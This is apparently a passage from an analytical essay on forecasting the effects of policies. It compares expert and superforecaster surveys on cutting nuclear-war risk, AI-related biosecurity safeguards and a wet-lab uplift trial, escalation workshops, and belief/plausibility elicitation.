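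| Seven states sign a treaty against making more material for weapons | 9% (0–22%) | 3% (0–11%) | 42% |
| All six together | 50% (31–80%) | 42% (24–75%) | 7% |

The two groups' estimates of the risk differed fivefold, but they ranked the policies in almost the same order. When every option addresses the same risk, R cancels in the formula, so disagreement about R doesn't change the ranking. The similar rankings also show that the groups had similar priors about which kinds of policy work, a question on which they could easily have disagreed.

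The spread within each group matters more than the gap between the groups. A quarter of the experts thought the network would remove 10% of the risk or less, and another quarter thought it would remove at least half. On sole authority, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought the change would raise the risk, because a president might respond too slowly in a crisis and adversaries might doubt American threats.

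If the six policies worked independently, the experts' medians would imply a combined cut of about 65%, so their answer of 50% suggests that they expected some overlap. The superforecasters' medians would imply about 36%, but they answered 42%. They may have thought that the policies reinforce one another. They may also have found it hard to imagine nuclear-armed states agreeing to all six without also imagining friendlier states, despite the instructions. (Medians don't have to multiply neatly, so this is only a hint.)

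It isn't clear where these beliefs about policy came from. Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile didn't expect the policies to reduce risk by significantly more or less than those who thought it was robust. Experts with more years in the field expected smaller reductions, perhaps because they had watched many promising agreements fail or had become more pessimistic with age. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, so we can't tell from the survey how these policies compare with building stronger arsenals, which some experts think would deter war.

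### The crisis communications network, step by step

The network would let leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in pairs or in groups, over a connection that could survive cyberattacks and physical damage. It would build on existing hotlines between pairs of adversaries. Participants who expected a large benefit often mentioned the Cuban Missile Crisis, when poor communication added to the danger. Those who expected little benefit said that some states already ignore their hotlines, that a leader could use the network to spread confusion, and that it would not address the causes of conflict.

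Multiplying each group's median baseline risk by its median percentage cut gives a rough estimate of the absolute benefit. This is 5% × 25% = 1.25 percentage points for experts, about eight times the 1% × 15% = 0.15 points for superforecasters. The table separates the effects of baseline risk and percentage cut by showing what each group's estimate would be if it adopted the other group's median for one of them.

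| | Network removes 25% of the risk | Network removes 15% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk of 5% | 1.25 points (experts) | 0.75 points |
| Baseline risk of 1% | 0.25 points | 0.15 points (superforecasters) |

The benefit changes by a factor of five down a column and by a factor of about 1.7 across a row. Most of the apparent disagreement about the network therefore comes from different estimates of how likely nuclear war is. Those estimates matter when comparing nuclear policy with pandemic prevention, but not when comparing the network with failsafe reviews.

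The products are only illustrations. Williams and colleagues calculated the absolute benefit for each participant and then took the median, which was 0.85 points for experts and 0.1 for superforecasters. These figures are lower than the products, but the experts' figure is still about eight and a half times the superforecasters'.

### Whether $500 million would get it adopted

All these estimates assume that governments adopt the policy. A donor also needs to know how much a campaign would raise the chance of adoption, which is p in the formula. Forecasts of policy effects often leave this out, but Williams and colleagues asked about it. The median expert gave the network a 15% chance of adoption, or 25% if a nonprofit received $500 million to campaign for it. The median superforecaster said 10% and 18%.

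Multiplying all three terms gives the value of the campaign:

**experts: 0.10 × 0.25 × 5% = 0.125 percentage points**

**superforecasters: 0.08 × 0.15 × 1% = 0.012 percentage points**

The gap between the two groups is now about tenfold. Baseline risk still contributes a factor of five, the effect of the policy 1.7, and the effect of the money 1.25, so on these figures the groups disagreed least about advocacy.

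But the estimate of p depends on which median one uses. The researchers calculated the factor by which the money would multiply each person's estimate, and the median factor was 1.4 for experts and 1.3 for superforecasters. Multiplying the starting chances by these medians raises the experts' estimate by six percentage points instead of ten, and the superforecasters' by three instead of eight.

This can affect which policy a donor should support. Experts gave failsafe reviews a 15% chance of adoption, rising to 30% with funding. Multiplying that 15-point gain by the 20% cut in risk gives 0.03, compared with 0.025 for the network, so the reviews look like the better use of the money. If we instead use the median estimates of how much funding multiplies the chance of adoption (1.5 for the reviews), the two campaigns tie at 0.015. When experts ranked the policies directly for funding, they preferred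 the network. They may have considered more than the chance of adoption, the effect of funding and the cut in risk, or they may not have multiplied these numbers together.

The adoption forecasts also came from a group with very few participants from eastern Europe or East Asia, which is a serious gap because the network needs Russia, China and North Korea to join. An American expert can judge fairly well how a hotline might help in a crisis but may know much less about whether North Korea would accept one.

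Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the benefit probably comes from preventing wars that kill far more people than the 10 million threshold. If every catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the experts' 0.125-percentage-point reduction in risk would save 12,500 lives in expectation, at $40,000 each, which is eight times the figure Thorstad quotes for malaria bed nets. If every catastrophe killed a billion, the cost would be $400 per life, less than a tenth of the bed net figure. The survey doesn't help a donor choose between these two estimates.

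### Policies adopted mainly in safer times

Telling participants to count only causal effects prevents one mistake, but a subtler problem remains. The states that agree to a policy may be the ones that need it least.

Suppose there are two equally likely futures, a friendly one with a 1% risk of nuclear catastrophe and a hostile one with a 9% risk. The average risk is 5%, which matches the median expert's estimate. If adopted, the network would cut the risk by a quarter in either future, but nuclear-armed states have a 28% chance of adopting it in the friendly future and a 2% chance in the hostile one. The average chance of adoption is 15%, which also matches the experts' median.

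A participant who followed the instructions would say that the network removes a quarter of a 5% risk, or 1.25 percentage points. But if states do adopt the network, the future is probably the friendly one, so the average benefit is less than 0.4 percentage points.

The 1.25 points would be right if someone could impose the network on the world at random, but a campaigner can't do that. The campaign's value depends on where its money changes the outcome. It would be much higher if the campaign could persuade hostile governments than if it only sped up adoption by friendly ones. To find out, researchers could ask for separate estimates of the chance of adoption in each kind of future.

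### The 2025 biological study

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* to study whether AI could help people cause an epidemic. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

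Participants then considered safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% with two sets of measures in place. The first required the most capable AI models to resist "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and to be closed, so that outsiders couldn't download and alter them. The second required companies in major economies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

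On these medians, the package would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added. The experts on nuclear war were far less optimistic about policy, forecasting that all six nuclear policies together would only halve the risk. This may be partly because the biological package targets a specific new source of danger, while a hotline does little about the rivalries that cause wars. But the package would remove 0.85 points only if the scenario happens. Someone who gives the scenario a 10% chance should expect a reduction of about 0.085 points a year from it, plus whatever the package achieves in other scenarios.

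The two studies' percentages aren't comparable either. Cutting the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 by 1.25 points saves at least 125,000 lives in expectation. Cutting one year's chance of an epidemic by 0.85 points saves at least 850, because its death threshold is a hundred times lower. Both definitions fall well short of existential catastrophe, so a donor who cares mainly about extinction would also need to estimate how often such disasters lead to it.

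Participants badly misjudged how soon the dangerous capabilities would arrive. Most did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats, another of the capabilities, had probably been reached too.

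The experts' forecasts implied that they thought the virology capability was unlikely to arrive in time to matter. They put the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall. To be consistent, they could have given it at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once it arrived, they should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5%, unless they had learned something else that was reassuring. They should also have changed their estimate of a policy's value, since safeguards are worth more against a danger that has arrived than against one expected in the 2030s.

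### Testing one link in the chain

Nobody can check most of these forecasts against the outcome. Suppose someone thinks the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. If 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 51%. A policy's effect is even harder to detect. If states build the communications network and no catastrophe follows, someone who thought a 25% cut in risk and no effect were equally likely should be 50.3% confident that the network worked.

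Williams and colleagues tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what the median expert will say. Some evidence from other geopolitical questions suggests that people who do this well also forecast events well. In the nuclear study, the third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe gave a median estimate of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. The most worried experts may be poor forecasters, or people with unusual views may simply overestimate how many others share them.

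Researchers can do better by testing one of the steps that would lead to the catastrophe. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates how AI affects biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group had access only to the internet, while the other also had AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with predictions from 77 superforecasters and experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

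| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that AI helped. Virologists made the least accurate predictions. Their median forecast for the group using AI was 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The samples were too small to show that superforecasters are generally better at this, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts in a subject can predict how well an intervention in it will work.

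AI did well on a virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners with lab work less than they expected. The second result weakens the case for raising the risk estimate to 1.5% as soon as AI passed the test, because passing turned out to be poor evidence of practical help, at least for mid-2025 models. Newer models might give a different result.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. If that happened, the median estimate was 0.7%. So forecasters saw the trial as relevant to the risk, but thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only roughly double it. An attacker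 would also have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials and avoid getting caught.

These forecasters gave a baseline of 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts had given before the news that o3 had matched the virologists. Yet Active Site first approached the Institute in August 2025, months after o3 had done so. The groups contained different people, and some may not have heard about o3. Even so, the matching baselines suggest that how people say they would react to an event may be a poor guide to what they will believe once it has happened. The same may be true of what they say about policies.

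The forecasters' answers also covered a notably narrower range in the second survey, after they had seen both the trial and each other's predictions. The trial may have persuaded them, or they may have moved towards the group's view. Weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration on AI produced much less convergence, which is some reason to think that the laboratory result partly caused the convergence here.

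### Supporting the same policy for different reasons

Two people can agree that a network would cut the risk by 25% while imagining completely different wars. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) looked at this problem in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They held three one-day workshops on possible conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each workshop began with four imaginary crises in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. Participants then estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, an adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, an adversary using a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

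For one of the crises with China, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. By one participant's figures, about one such crisis in eleven would reach it. Such gaps arise partly because the probabilities of five steps are multiplied together. A 10% chance at each step gives an overall chance of one in 100,000, while a 1% chance at each step gives one in 10 billion.

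Participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. A crisis could skip thresholds, so there were 16 possible paths to an attack on a US state. On average, participants' numbers implied a 70–75% chance that such an attack would follow the path they thought most likely, but in each crisis they were split among five to eight different paths. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was almost certain that the attack would come without crossing any earlier threshold, and another was certain that it would come only after crossing all of them.

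These beliefs should affect what people think a policy can do. A hotline gives leaders several chances to stop a war that grows slowly out of misunderstandings, but it may not help at all if a leader suddenly decides to strike an American city. At the Russia workshop, participants who blamed Western misunderstanding of Russian intentions tended to favour better communication, while those who thought NATO was failing to deter Russia wanted stronger deterrence.

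To find out which steps mattered most, Kwong and colleagues calculated how much a 1% cut in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. If 70% of someone's estimated risk passes through a particular step, a 1% cut there reduces the total risk by 0.7%. The three workshops' estimates of the danger differed hugely, but their rankings of the steps were fairly similar, with the later steps usually near the top. One earlier step, an adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert before many people have died, also scored high.

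At the second and third workshops, the researchers told participants which step mattered most according to their own estimates and asked for a practical way to make that step less likely. Participants often struggled, and mostly recommended what they would have recommended before the exercise. One explanation is that few good policies exist for the hours after a nuclear attack. Another is that participants already had preferred policies, and making the estimates didn't change those preferences. If so, asking people for probabilities may show what they believe about a danger but not why they support a policy.

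The workshops were a pilot, and their design may have exaggerated some of this. Participants had to estimate each step to the next threshold but could leave out paths that skipped a threshold, which may have made orderly escalation look more likely. Some participants had little training in probability and found the exercise difficult. Each workshop dealt with a different adversary, so the researchers couldn't tell whether results differed because of the adversary or the participants.

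### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much a forecaster knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends asking for two further numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

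He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The gap between belief and plausibility is your ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

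Suppose Maria and Omar both say there is a 50% chance that leaders would use the communications network in a crisis. Maria has studied how leaders used earlier hotlines and found strong evidence on both sides, while Omar has hardly looked at the evidence.

| | Evidence that they would (belief) | Evidence that they wouldn't | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
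| Omar | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Omar and Maria would give the same probability in a survey. But a good history of hotlines could easily change Omar's mind, while Maria would probably learn little from it, so a funder deciding whether to pay for more research would want to know which of them is typical.

People who give different probabilities can also hold the same belief. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had strong evidence against one and the concerned group had almost no evidence either way. Nobody asked them the extra questions, and he doesn't claim that this is what they thought. Their arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ.

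His formula for turning evidence into a probability divides the evidence in favour by the total evidence. This ignores whatever the person doesn't know, which is where a prior matters most. Someone who has seen many such dice and knows that they usually have only one star would not assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

Combining several experts' estimates is also awkward. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remainder for each is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the remainder is instead evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method puts both belief and plausibility at 4.2%, while another puts belief at 3% and plausibility at 32%. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that people may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability because they have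 had less practice. The two extra questions still take little effort to ask, even if researchers only report the answers separately.

### Conditional forecasts about AI policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts as part of its work, but the Institute's newer AI forecasts are mostly conditional on how fast AI improves. In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts attribute about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if its capabilities advance rapidly. That estimate helps in choosing between AI and other dangers, but not between an AI law and a research grant. Lifland's estimates of how many months Amodei's proposed law would delay AI are closer to what that choice requires, but they don't cover how much risk the delay would remove.

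A study of AI laws could copy the nuclear survey's instruction to count only causal effects and its question about what $500 million would achieve. It would also have to establish what would happen without the law. Forecasters in the newer study disagreed about whether warning events would lead governments to impose protections before a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's population. Suppose two people agree that a strict law would remove 40% of the risk compared with having no such law. The first expects governments never to pass one unless campaigners succeed now, and so estimates that a successful campaign would cut the risk by 40%. The second sees a 75% chance that a warning event will produce the same law in time anyway, so the estimated reduction from a successful campaign now is only about 14%.
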